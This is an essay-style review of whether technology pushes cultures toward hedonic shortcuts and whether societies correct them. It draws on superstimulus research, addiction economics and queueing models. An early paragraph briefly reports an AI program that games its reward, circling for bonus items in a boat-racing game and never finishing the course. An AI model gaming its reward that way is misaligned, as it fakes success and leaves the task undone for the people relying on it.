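# Does technology push cultures toward hedonic shortcuts, and do societies correct it?

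## What wireheading means for a person and for a culture

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of a reward signal without the result that the signal evolved, or was designed, to track. The standard example is a wire in the brain that delivers a burst of reward at the press of a button. Some writers apply the word to whole societies. They argue that technology keeps making the feeling of success easier to get than success itself, and that habits, markets and norms shift toward the feeling. Others reply that societies notice when a pleasure does damage and change their ways, as many did with cigarettes. Some of this dispute is about facts, and some arises because people use the same few words for different things.

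The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's story *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), a man apparently starves in his apartment while a current runs into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven called such people wireheads. The story drew on experiments from the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains. In The Conversation, the historian Thomas Moynihan and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg trace the idea through philosophy to artificial intelligence, where researchers use the word for a program that collects its reward without doing its task. One program, set to play a boat-racing game, kept circling to pick up bonus items and never finished the course.

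Tomasik (2014), an essayist on ethics and suffering, counts any faking of a reward signal as wireheading, including drugs that mimic natural pleasure signals. Most everyday products do something milder. A hedonic shortcut is a product or practice that gives people a feeling they are motivated to seek without the result that the motive served. Artificial sweetener is a small example, because it provides a sweet taste without the energy that used to come with it.

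### Giant eggs and candy bars

A superstimulus is an exaggerated cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural cue does. The idea comes from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who offered nesting birds fake eggs and found that they preferred bigger, more boldly marked fakes to their own. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples chose a bright blue dummy with black polka dots that was so large they kept sliding off it.

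This happens because an innate response depends on a few simple features of an object, not on the whole object. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers*, called these features sign stimuli and described how to find them. Herring gulls would sit on wooden eggs of the right shape whether the eggs were blue, yellow, black or white. Red eggs were an exception because their shape made the gull start to sit but their colour made it peck. A male stickleback courted a crude model with a swollen belly more intensely than a complete dead female with a normal belly. Tinbergen represented the principle as a sum. If *i* is the animal's internal motivation and *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are the strengths of the outside cues, the animal responds when *i* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ passes a threshold. The animal can therefore respond even when a cue is missing, if the others are strong enough. This would also explain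 the giant egg, where one exaggerated cue makes up for everything the fake lacks.

Birds never needed an upper limit on the egg size they prefer, because no bird can lay an egg bigger than itself, the science writer Nicklas Brendborg points out in Gulf Today's *How to calm down an overstimulated brain* (2026). His human parallel is strawberry-flavoured candy, which isolates what makes strawberries taste good. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) gives a more famous example, the candy bar. It packs sugar, salt and fat more densely than any food hunter-gatherers met, so it fits the taste buds we inherited from them better than any real food did. The glossary at LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's essays circulate, includes harm in its definition of a superstimulus. It seems better to leave harm out, since we still need to find out whether a given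 product does damage.

Animals meet superstimuli in the wild as well as in the laboratory. Cuckoo chicks in other birds' nests beg with calls that resemble those of a whole brood, and reed warblers bring them extra food. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), an article on the work of the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, therefore goes too far in saying that animals meet superstimuli only in the laboratory, but its claim that people live among ones of their own making is fair. Exaggerated signals do not always work, however. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports a playback experiment in which barn swallows heard cuckoo calls and fed their young no more often; the males fed them less. Learning matters too, according to work on a cichlid fish that Tinbergen cites. Males that had grown up alone courted very simple dummies,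 while males with normal company courted only live females. Tinbergen warned that the evidence was scanty, but if experience can make an animal harder to fool, the same could hold for people who grow up around candy.

### Wanting without liking

Hedonic shortcuts are often pleasant, but pleasure may not be why people take them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews three decades of evidence that the pleasure of having a reward ("liking") and the pull toward it ("wanting") are separate processes in the brain. Dopamine drives wanting, although popular writing still treats it as the pleasure chemical.

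In the early experiments, researchers judged pleasure from facial expressions. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions of some rats' brains. Those rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet when a sweet solution ran into their mouths they licked their lips as other rats do. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more keenly but showed no sign of liking it more. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

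In one study, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine so low that it produced no feeling and no detectable change in heart or circulation. They told the researchers that both buttons were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on such results. In vulnerable people, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system over-reactive to the drug and its cues, and the change can last for months or years after they stop. "Wanting" then grows while "liking" stays level or falls. They note that only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4 per cent of those who take prescribed opioids for pain go on to problematic use. Most of the evidence concerns drugs, but they say the same process may play a role in behavioural addictions.

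Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from the ordinary word. In ordinary speech, a person who wants to be fit has a goal and can state it. The "wanting" that a cue sets off needs no goal, according to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, a review of gambling research, adds that it can be unconscious or unpleasant. So someone can reach for a thing, get little enjoyment from it and wish they had left it alone. A hedonic shortcut can therefore keep people coming back for a feeling it seldom delivers, while sales figures and hours of use record only that people bought or used it.

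### From a person to a culture

A culture has no reward circuit, so it can wirehead only in an extended sense. Its direction depends on what sells, what draws an audience, what earns praise and what parents teach their children to admire. Each of these signals once roughly tracked some result that people needed. A culture wireheads when its shared habits, markets and norms come to reward the signal instead of the result.

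Markets and norms can shift a culture toward hedonic shortcuts without anyone being an addict. Yudkowsky notes that buyers can taste sugar but not healthfulness, so sellers have a strong incentive to make food tasty and no equally strong one to make it healthy. His example of a norm is beauty. He describes an advertisement in which make-up, careful photography and image editing turn an ordinary woman into a billboard model. Real women then compete with someone who does not exist. The shift can consist of millions of small choices, each sensible enough given what everyone else is buying or admiring.

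Tomasik, crediting a friend, writes in a single paragraph that society as a whole is moving "somewhat in the direction of wireheading". He lists junk food, movies, video games, sex with birth control and spiritual devotion among the ways people satisfy their wants without gaining anything for survival or power. This is more a remark than an argument, since he measures nothing, and spiritual devotion is far older than the technology the other items depend on. The case that technology in particular drives the trend needs a mechanism, which the essayist Paul Graham, among others, has tried to supply.

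Tomasik's own essay also contains a reason for doubt. He writes a parent's motives as a sum, with the parent's own happiness at full weight and each child's at half:

utility = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × happiness of child 1 + 0.5 × happiness of child 2

A device that produced perfect bliss would increase a parent's pleasure but leave the children uncared for, so a parent who understood the device would refuse it. People who care about things outside their own heads have a motive to resist wireheading, and a society has many such people.

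The fear is also much older than the products people now attach it to. Moynihan and Sandberg trace it to Victorian Britain, where the biologist Ray Lankester watched parasitic barnacles lose their heads and limbs once a host fed them and wondered whether comfortable humanity was "tending to the condition of intellectual barnacles". In the 1930s the novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a civilisation that collapses because of skullcaps that stimulate the brain directly. By 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem had connected Olds's rats with cinema, pornography and Disneyland. Moynihan and Sandberg conclude that an idea that keeps coming back may be a preconception. It may also keep coming back because it is partly true, and we can't tell which from its age.

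### Two standards of error

Calling any of this a mistake requires a standard, and writers on the subject use two, often without saying which. One is fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants, which differs from happiness and from what people value. The other is considered values, meaning what people endorse wanting after reflection rather than what they want in the moment. Biologists of addiction tend to use the fitness standard. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, a review, quotes the view that drugs "induce a false signal of a fitness benefit". The difference between the standards is easy to miss because a heavy drug user who loses interest in food, sex and friends is doing badly by both.

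Whether a behavior counts as wireheading can depend on whether it is judged by fitness or by people's considered values. Sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children, and contraception keeps the pleasure while preventing the children, so by the standard of fitness it is a nearly pure hedonic shortcut. By the standard of considered values it is usually not a mistake, since people plan it calmly and in advance, often for the sake of a job, a marriage or the children they already have. Cigarettes are nearly the reverse. Most of the deaths they cause come after the age at which people have children, so they reduce the number of descendants only modestly, but a great many smokers wish they had never started. Someone worried about birth rates and someone worried about slot machines can therefore both talk of a wireheading culture and mean quite different failures.

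Tomasik takes seriously the possibility that the two standards would converge if people thought hard enough. If motives evolved as a crude way of tracking fitness, one way to idealise them would be to make them track it more accurately, and a perfectly reflective person would then try to spread copies of their genes. He finds this idea concerning and rejects it, because he does not care about propagating his genes and finds his purpose elsewhere. He seems right to reject it, since a motive's origin does not oblige anyone to serve its original function. Fitness still helps predict which values will last, because a group that leaves no descendants must persuade others to adopt its values, or those values will disappear.

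Considered values are harder to count than births. The nearest measure is of self-control problems, the gap between how much of something people consume and how much they say in advance they want to consume. This measure misses collective traps, in which people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it. Someone in such a trap may use the product exactly as much as they planned, because quitting while others stay would be worse than continuing.

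### Value drift

Value drift is change in what people or societies value that their earlier selves would not endorse on reflection. It is narrower than value change in general, which is constant and much of which is welcome to the people who live through it. In an analysis of machines, Tomasik tentatively suggests that an agent that judges an action by the values it will hold afterwards can rewrite itself to be satisfied with anything, while an agent that judges by the values it holds beforehand will see the rewriting as a loss. A culture that asks only whether people are content with the present arrangement is judging by the values they hold after the change, and almost any change would pass that test.

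This makes drift hard to see from inside a culture. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, on OUPblog, uses the term "hedonic normalization" for people's tendency to find the technology they grew up with normal. He says the dung and flies in Pompeii's streets did not distress Pompeians as they would a modern visitor. Agar is writing about happiness, but if the same thing happens with values, a generation raised on a shortcut will not remember what the shortcut replaced, and the people best placed to object will have grown old or died.

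Cultural drift and lock-in are easy to confuse with value drift. The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean change in shared norms that selection no longer steers toward what helps a culture survive. His term concerns survival, not whether people would endorse the change. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions can no longer easily change, whether or not anyone would endorse them.

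### What would count as a correction

A correction happens when a society notices a harm, changes its norms, law or technology, and the harm then falls and stays lower. Five questions break that down:

1. Did people notice the harm? Yudkowsky suspects that regulators look for "failure modes spectacular enough to get into the newspaper" and pass over products that do low-grade damage to many people. He offers no data, but a player who dies after 58 hours straight at a game makes a story in a way that a slightly worse diet does not.
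2. Did norms or law change? Alarm is cheap, and a society can worry about a product for decades while using more of it.
3. Did the harm fall? Sales of the product can drop while people move to a substitute that is as bad.
4. How long did it take? The fair starting point is when the product came into wide use, because the damage begins before anyone has proved it.
5. Did the change last, and at what cost? A ban that collapses after ten years, or that fills the prisons, is a poor sort of correction.

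Showing that societies *reliably* correct themselves takes more than several examples of them doing it. The famous examples are known because they succeeded, so a fair count also has to include the shortcuts that nobody managed to curb and the ones whose harm nobody has noticed, which are hard to list. The society's response must also have caused the improvement. Robinson and Berridge note that many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. A wave of drug use can therefore recede as its users age, and people will credit a law that passed in the meantime.

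How fast harmful new shortcuts arrive also matters. If they arrive at a steady rate of λ per decade and a society takes *T* decades on average to correct each one, then in the long run about λ × *T* of them will be uncorrected at any given time. As a made-up example, one arrival per decade and a delay of four decades would leave four uncorrected. If arrivals rose to three per decade and the delay stayed the same, twelve would be uncorrected, even though the society would still correct every one eventually. To hold the number steady as arrivals sped up, the society would have to shorten its delay in proportion.

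## The argument that technology favours hedonic shortcuts

Several writers expect hedonic shortcuts to arrive faster than societies can deal with them. They wrote essays, not proofs, and each of them stresses a different part of the reasoning, but together they rely on four premises:

1. Minds evolved to follow cues of success, because they cannot perceive success itself.
2. Technology cuts the cost of the cues faster than it cuts the cost of the results.
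3. Markets select the products that hold customers best, whether or not those products do them any good.
4. People and their customs develop resistance more slowly than companies develop products.

They conclude that a society will spend more and more of its time and money on the cues, leaving less for the results.

### How cues become cheap

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Miller (2006) argues that an evolved mind cannot track its own fitness, so it follows indirect cues, such as a good taste or an attractive face, that used to go along with survival and healthy children. He thinks technology is fairly good at improving people's real prospects but even better at supplying the cues without the effects, which he calls "fake fitness". For example, soda costs much less than fresh juice, and watching the sitcom *Friends* takes less effort than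 having real friends. He calls the pull of such products the Great Temptation.

These examples are easy to recognise, but they don't establish that the cost of cues falls faster than the cost of results. His broader evidence is that most inventions around 1900, such as cars and vacuum cleaners, changed the physical world, while by 2005 firms such as IBM, Canon and Sony had replaced firms like Boeing as the companies with the most patents. This is weak support, since the new leaders also made chips and equipment that hospitals and factories use.

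*Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) offers a longer history. In ancient times, people knew only a few ways to get pleasure without its biological function, among them alcohol, opium, overeating and gambling. Contact with the Americas brought nicotine and cocaine to the West, chemists added heroin and LSD, and by the start of this century there were thousands of psychoactive drugs. Turchin and Denkenberger claim that the number of methods is growing exponentially while prices fall, but they give no figures over time for either. A count would also exaggerate the change, because many "designer drugs" are slight alterations of known ones, made to get around the law or save money.

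The most direct shortcut, stimulating the brain through electrodes implanted deep inside it, is still expensive. Turchin and Denkenberger put the cost of implantation at $30,000 to $50,000. They describe a woman who had such electrodes for chronic pain and found that one of them also aroused her sexually. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. For now, the need for brain surgery keeps almost everyone from using such a device.

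They worry more about methods that can spread as knowledge alone, because price no longer limits their use. The "choking game", in which teenagers cut off their own air for a brief high, needs no supplier, and it killed at least 82 young people in the United States between 1995 and 2007. In 2015 researchers engineered a yeast that makes the opioid hydrocodone. If people could brew strong drugs at home, police could no longer control the supply by intercepting shipments.

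In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, Graham (2010) doubts that societies can keep useful inventions and skip the harmful ones. He describes technological progress as making things do more of what people want. An engineer who gets more power out of a solar cell and a chemist who turns opium into heroin are doing the same kind of work, and the difference is that people want to want solar power but not heroin. He thinks a government could hold back the bad kind of progress only to a limited extent without becoming a police state, and that even this would slow the good kind.

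### What markets select, and what resists them

Easily produced cues matter more when companies have a reason to sell them, and Yudkowsky argues in his 2007 essay on superstimuli that competition gives them one. He guesses that a company able to make its game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers. The figures are made up, but the argument requires only that customers choose the game with the strongest pull. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep making games more addictive even when players lose their jobs and can't pay for a subscription, because a company that holds back would lose customers to its competitors.

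Illegal trade works in a similar way. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a more potent drug earns a cartel more money per kilogram and is easier to smuggle, so prohibition can favour more concentrated products. Legal companies online have a quicker method, which is to test their products on users. *The age of superstimuli*, a blog essay, describes social media sites whose owners have tested every detail to keep people on them for longer. Such tests compare how different groups of visitors respond to different versions of a page. A company can end up with the version that people find hardest to leave without knowing why it works or intending any harm.

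Some people never start a game because they expect to lose control over how much they play, and a product with a bad enough reputation will lose these customers. How much this restrains a market depends on how well people predict their own behaviour.

The premise that resistance is slow is harder to assess, because "resistance" covers several things that change at different speeds. Inherited temperament shifts over many generations, customs may shift within one, and a person can decide to be careful at any time. Miller means psychology. He writes that when the printing press arrived, people read more novels and had fewer children, and only a few curmudgeons complained. Graham means customs, and he estimates that "antibodies" against cigarettes took about a century to form. He adds that it isn't enough to be suspicious of new things, because old ones change too, as the internet did when it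 became addictive while he was already using it.

*The age of superstimuli* predicts that banning addictive algorithms will be far harder than banning addictive substances. Turchin and Denkenberger think societies have generally coped with dangerous addictions in the past, because these either progressed slowly enough for people to develop countermeasures or affected only a small part of the population. But they worry that very rapid change could remove both protections.

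### Ten hours and a falling price

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion still depends on an assumption about how readily people substitute the imitation for the real thing. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Imagine a person with 10 hours a week for company, who can spend them with friends or watching a series that gives some of the same feeling. The price of each is the time it takes to get one unit of that feeling. At the start both cost one hour. The price of friends stays the same, while the price of the series falls by half each decade as its makers learn to pack more feeling into an hour. If the person weights the two sources equally, a standard formula from economics gives the time they spend with friends:

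hours with friends = 10 ÷ (1 + p^(1 − s))

Here *p* is the price of the imitation divided by the price of the real good. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how strongly people switch toward whichever good becomes relatively cheaper.

| Invented illustration | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the imitation, in hours | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
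| Hours with friends if s = 2 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Hours with friends if s = 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Hours with friends if s = 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

Time with friends collapses only when *s* is above 1, meaning the series is a close substitute for seeing friends. When *s* is exactly 1, the person gets much more out of the same five hours of viewing and sees friends as often as before. When *s* is below 1, they get their fill of the series sooner and spend the saved time with friends. The argument that technology crowds out real goods therefore assumes that people treat the imitation as a close substitute, and none of the essays tests this assumption.

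The argument also assumes that the real good does not become easier to get at the same rate as the imitation. If cheap travel and messaging also halved the effort of seeing friends each decade, *p* would stay at 1 and the person would keep spending five hours with them, whatever the value of *s*. The fixed budget of 10 hours is another assumption, since extra viewing might replace housework or boredom instead of time with friends. Some imitations also lead people to the real thing, as when someone watches tennis and then takes it up.

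*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) puts the long-run price elasticity of cigarettes at about 0.6. At that elasticity, halving the price would raise smoking by roughly half, and smokers would spend less on cigarettes in total. If demand for the series responded the same way, people would have more time for friends. The comparison is loose, since people spend mainly money on cigarettes, not hours, but it points to a second kind of damage. Harm to the lungs depends on how many cigarettes people smoke, not on the share of their budget that cigarettes take up. When harm depends on the dose, a falling price can hurt people even if they give up nothing else.

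Becker and Murphy's model also predicts that when an addictive good becomes permanently cheaper, consumption rises only a little at first but keeps rising for years, because each year's use makes the next year's more attractive. A study done soon after a price cut could therefore find that an imitation hardly competes with the real good, even if it does compete over twenty years.

### Whether heavy use is an error

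Economists disagree about whether someone who turns to the cheap cue is making a mistake. Becker and Murphy claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that people look ahead and follow a consistent plan. In simplified form, their model is:

satisfaction now = u(y, c, S)

change in S = c − dS

Here *c* is current use of the addictive good, *y* is everything else the person consumes, and *S* is the stock of past use, whose effects wear off at rate *d*. With a harmful good, a larger stock makes life worse but the next dose more attractive. A rational smoker adds the future harm to the shop price of a cigarette and smokes if the cigarette still seems worth it.

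On their definition a person is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. In the model this happens when:

(ρ + 2d) × a > b

Here, *a* is how much past use increases the appeal of present use, *b* is how steeply the harm of an extra dose rises with the stock, and ρ is how heavily the person discounts the future. Impatient people are more at risk because future harm counts for less in their decisions.

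Strongly addictive goods also have a tipping point. Above a certain stock of past consumption, use climbs to a high level and stays there, and below it use falls to nothing. This would explain why few people smoke just a little and why strong addictions tend to end abruptly. It also means that a lower price can turn people who would have quit into permanent users.

As evidence that smokers look ahead, Becker and Murphy cite the 34 per cent fall in cigarette consumption per person within 11 years of the US Surgeon General's first report on the dangers of smoking in 1964. This counts against the idea that smokers ignore the future altogether. But their standard of rationality is weak, and they acknowledge that it would include someone who gives the future almost no weight. They also accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that unhappiness often causes the addiction and that these people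 would be unhappier still if somebody stopped them.

The main alternative keeps the planning and drops the assumption that people stick to their plans. O’Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, compare two ways of adding up satisfaction over time:

consistent: u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

present-biased: u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

The factor δ discounts each further period by the same proportion. The factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, also discounts everything in the future relative to the present.

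Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cigarette tomorrow will bring 8 units of pleasure and then 10 units of harm the day after, with β at 0.7 and δ at 1. Today, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the person discounts both, values the cigarette at 0.7 × (8 − 10) = −1.4, and plans not to smoke. Tomorrow, the pleasure is immediate, so the person discounts only the harm, values the cigarette at 8 − 0.7 × 10 = 1, and smokes. A consistent person would value it at −2 on both days and refuse it.

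The two models are hard to tell apart in data on smoking. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, studied the weeks or months between the day an American state passed a rise in cigarette tax and the day it took effect. They used birth records, which cover about 4 million births a year and note how much each mother smoked. They estimated that when a state announced a tax that would add 10 per cent to the price, women cut their smoking by about 1.5 per cent before the price went up. These smokers did look ahead, but present-biased smokers who look ahead would also cut down, and the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish the two kinds of smoker. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, still described this as one of the main empirical problems of the rational theory, and they proposed a test to solve it.

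What smokers say and do about quitting is better evidence. Gruber and Köszegi report that 56 per cent of American high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent of those had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72 per cent of those who didn't expect to. Smokers in one study tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit, a penalty that people who stick to their plans would not need.

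Gruber and Köszegi concede that some of this might be people gambling that an attempt to quit will be easy, but they doubt that smokers could learn so slowly. Ericson and Laibson write in *Intertemporal Choice* (2018) that researchers studying impatience in general have moved from asking whether the consistent formula is accurate to asking which model best explains why people depart from it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that, in realistic conditions, present bias plausibly makes addiction severely harmful only when people are at least partly unaware of their self-control problems. They distinguish "sophisticates", who know that they will be tempted later, from "naifs", who don't. A sophisticate may refuse a first cigarette because they foresee what would follow, while a naif who is already addicted always means to quit soon and keeps putting it off. Young people are a particular concern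 because, in the model, temptation peaks in youth and naifs who start then may never stop. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* estimated demand separately by age and education and found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

How much to tax cigarettes depends heavily on which side of this dispute is right. If smokers are rational and consistent, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they are present-biased, it should also cover the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi estimate at around $30 a pack, about 100 times the harm to others. Even modest present bias would justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

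Becker and Murphy's view implies that cheaper shortcuts mostly make people better off by their own standards, even if their fitness falls. That is hard to believe of cigarettes, given the evidence on failed plans to quit. But few people make serious plans to give up novels or television, so this evidence doesn't show that most time spent on them is a mistake. Both models also describe only one user at a time, so neither can represent a collective trap.

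### Whether addictiveness is accelerating

Graham expects the world's addictiveness to increase more in the 40 years after 2010 than it did in the 40 years before, unless the technology behind addictive products follows different laws from technology in general. He also writes that no one doubts the process is accelerating.

A critic doubted the argument of Graham's essay in 2019 because it considers only one of two forces. Technology improves, but making things addictive probably also gets harder, because people found the easy cases long ago. Chemists have already refined opium into heroin, for example, and nobody can make that discovery again. Similarly, it now takes many more scientists to make the same number of discoveries.

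The disagreement is about which of two rates is larger. If the effort and skill that go into addictive products grow at *g* per cent a year, and the difficulty of each further improvement grows at *h* per cent, the pace of improvement grows at roughly *g* − *h*. Graham's argument holds only if *g* is larger than *h*. If they are equal, products still become more addictive, but by the same amount each decade. A society that takes a fixed time to respond would then have a constant backlog of uncorrected shortcuts.

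Nobody in this exchange measures either rate. The critic's reply works best within a single line of products, such as opioids, though even there fentanyl, which is far stronger and made without opium, came after heroin. The reply works less well across technologies, because a new technology can bring a fresh supply of easy cases, as computers did by making addictive video games possible. Turchin and Denkenberger expected something like this. They wrote that an explosion of brain-stimulating technologies could come within 10 to 30 years (between 2028 and 2048), and they expected AI to tailor games and social networks to each user. These are reasons to take acceleration seriously, but Graham was wrong to treat it as beyond doubt.

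### Silent aliens and human extinction

Miller takes the argument furthest. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were, given that the galaxy has 100 billion stars and an intelligent species could colonise it in a few million years. Miller suggests that the aliens got hooked on computer games rather than blowing themselves up. He supposes that most intelligent species spend more and more time on their pleasures and less on their children, until they gradually die out.

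This explains the silence only if it happens almost everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand civilisations had reached our level of technology and that each had the same independent chance of resisting. For at least even odds that none resisted, that chance would have to be about 1 in 1,400 or lower. Nearly every lineage within each civilisation would also have to succumb, because a few that kept having children could repopulate the planet.

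Miller expects some lineages to resist, inherit the earth and even make contact with their counterparts elsewhere. If so, the Great Temptation only delays a civilisation. A delay of ten thousand human generations, or about 250,000 years, would be short compared with the few million years it would take to colonise the galaxy. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise think that natural selection would probably prevent widespread wireheading from ending a civilisation's development. They observe that most people aren't interested in opiates even though they know about them and could get them, and speculate that some minds may come to act more on rules than on rewards.

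They also consider it very unlikely that stimulating the brain's reward centre would cause human extinction on its own, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing it at once. The variety of pleasures available gives some protection, because moving between many of them is more like ordinary life than like pressing a button. They think wireheading could at most contribute to a collapse, through overdoses, neglected health and fewer births, and that other disasters might then complete the collapse.

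For that to happen, a product would have to meet demanding conditions. It would have to be easy to obtain and use, draw people toward ever higher doses, give users a motive to pass it on, and seem harmless at first. Heroin fails the last condition because nearly everybody knows it is harmful. The most dangerous product would kill at an intermediate speed, because one that killed quickly would scare people off and one that killed very slowly would leave time for countermeasures. Turchin and Denkenberger leave open whether people would have enough time to adapt to such a product.

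## The argument that societies correct themselves

Alcohol and opium are thousands of years old, and most of the societies that used them survived. One explanation is that societies learn. When a product hurts some of its first users, other people find out why, and habits and then laws change until the product does less damage. Graham calls the new habits "antibodies". He worries about addictiveness, but he thinks societies eventually develop these habits.

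### From the first victims to the law

Graham gives the example of cigarettes, which he says spread like an infectious disease through a population never before exposed to it. Smoking became so ordinary that his parents kept ashtrays for guests, although neither of them smoked. The early victims of any new addiction serve as a warning to later generations. As knowledge of the dangers of smoking spread, customs changed. In the 20 years before he wrote, smoking went from something film stars did in publicity photographs to something small groups of addicts did outside office buildings. Legislation caused much of the change, but he thinks it could not have passed if customs had not already changed.

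The order of those last two steps is less certain than he suggests. The smokers stood outside office buildings largely because rules kept them from smoking inside, so the law helped create the seedy image he attributes to custom. Law and custom probably reinforced each other, with mild disapproval making a mild rule possible and the rule making smoking look worse. His argument about laws that get far ahead of custom is stronger. He cites Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as evidence that bans often do more harm than good, and Turchin and Denkenberger note that people continued to abuse alcohol during the ban.

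Any of these steps can fail. People learn nothing from the first victims if nobody connects their illness with the product. The connection is easy to make when a video game player collapses at the keyboard, but hard when a disease takes thirty years to appear. Even when people know about the harm, customs may not change. In a collective trap, everyone can know that a product is harmful and still use it because their friends do.

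Graham estimates that the whole process took about 100 years for cigarettes. But he expects customs to protect people less and less unless societies learn to develop them fast enough to keep up with new addictions.

### How many shortcuts stay uncorrected

Two numbers determine how many shortcuts are uncorrected at any time: how often new ones arrive and how long each correction takes. Multiplying them is an application of Little's law, a theorem about queues:

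L = λ × W

*L* is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average number arriving per unit of time, and *W* is the average time each one stays. In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) looks back on the proof he published in 1961. In an example from MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, a college that admits 6,000 students a year and keeps them for two years on average has 12,000 students at any time. The numbers below are invented, except for the 100 years, which is Graham's rough estimate for a single product.

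| Invented illustration | New shortcuts | Years to correct each one | Uncorrected at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arrivals | one every 25 years | 100 | 4 |
| Fast arrivals, same delay | one every 5 years | 100 | 20 |
| Fast arrivals, shorter delay | one every 5 years | 20 | 4 |

With fast arrivals and the longer delay, the society still deals with every shortcut within a century, but someone who wants to avoid them all has to refuse twenty that most of their neighbours accept. Graham expected something like this when he wrote that what most people do and what works best would move further apart, and that anyone trying to live well would seem eccentric.

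The calculation assumes a steady state, in which arrivals and departures balance over the long run, as Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) explains. A society whose technology is speeding up is not in a steady state. Suppose that new shortcuts go from arriving every 25 years to arriving every 5, and that each correction still takes exactly 100 years. For the next century the society still corrects one shortcut every 25 years, because those shortcuts arrived before the jump. Meanwhile, the number of uncorrected shortcuts rises from 4 to 8 after 25 years, 12 after 50, and 20 after 100. Anyone who looked only at the corrections would see no change during that century. If the arrival rate kept doubling every 25 years, the society would never reach a steady state, and with a fixed delay the backlog would eventually double every 25 years too.

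The balance also fails if a society never corrects some shortcuts, because those accumulate. If one in ten were permanent and a new shortcut arrived every five years, the society would gain two permanent ones each century.

The delay itself is hard to measure. Little also proves the law for a limited period in which the system starts and ends empty, as a supermarket does each day. History has no such end point, so some corrections are always unfinished. Among products that are thirty years old, a society has corrected only the quick cases and is still working on the slow ones. An average over the known successes therefore makes societies look faster than they are.

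According to a sociology textbook from UEN Pressbooks, technology can spread through a society in months, but ideas and beliefs can take generations to change. Cutting the delay from 100 years to 20, which is less than a generation, would require people to change their own habits instead of waiting for their children to grow up with different ones.

Graham suggests that customs could develop faster if they were mass-produced. He suspects that the revival of evangelical Christianity in the United States was partly a reaction to drugs, as parents whose children wouldn't listen to them hoped they might listen to God. He offers no evidence for this, and he dislikes the approach because he thinks people who adopt it end up rejecting science as well as drugs. Individuals can instead work out their own customs, as he did by taking long hikes and doing without an iPhone. A person can do this in weeks,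 but it doesn't protect anyone else.

The American sociologist William Ogburn described a similar backlog long before Graham. He called the delay between an invention and a society's adjustment to it "cultural lag." The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that, on his theory, new lags should appear as old ones disappear whenever technology keeps changing fast. Critics called the idea subjective, and *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that it appealed to social scientists who wanted to look impartial while taking sides. The table above is also subjective, because somebody has to decide which products are harmful and when a society has adjusted to them. Someone who counts television as a harmful shortcut will find a longer backlog than someone who doesn't.

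### A law of power and restraint

The Russian psychologist Akop Nazaretyan thought that the societies that survived had met a condition like Graham's many times. Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, calls it the law of techno-humanitarian balance. The more powerful a society's tools and weapons are, the better it must restrain people's behaviour if it is to survive. He writes this as:

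Sᵢ = f₁(R) ÷ f₂(T)

In *Technology and Psychology*, Nazaretyan uses Sᵢ for internal sustainability, a society's ability to avoid catastrophes of its own making. *T* is the society's technological power, and *R* is the quality of its cultural regulation, which includes law and order, values and norms. A society's ability to withstand outside shocks, such as a change of climate or an invasion, rises with *T*. More powerful technology therefore makes a society safer from outside threats but more vulnerable to its people's moods and its leaders' actions.

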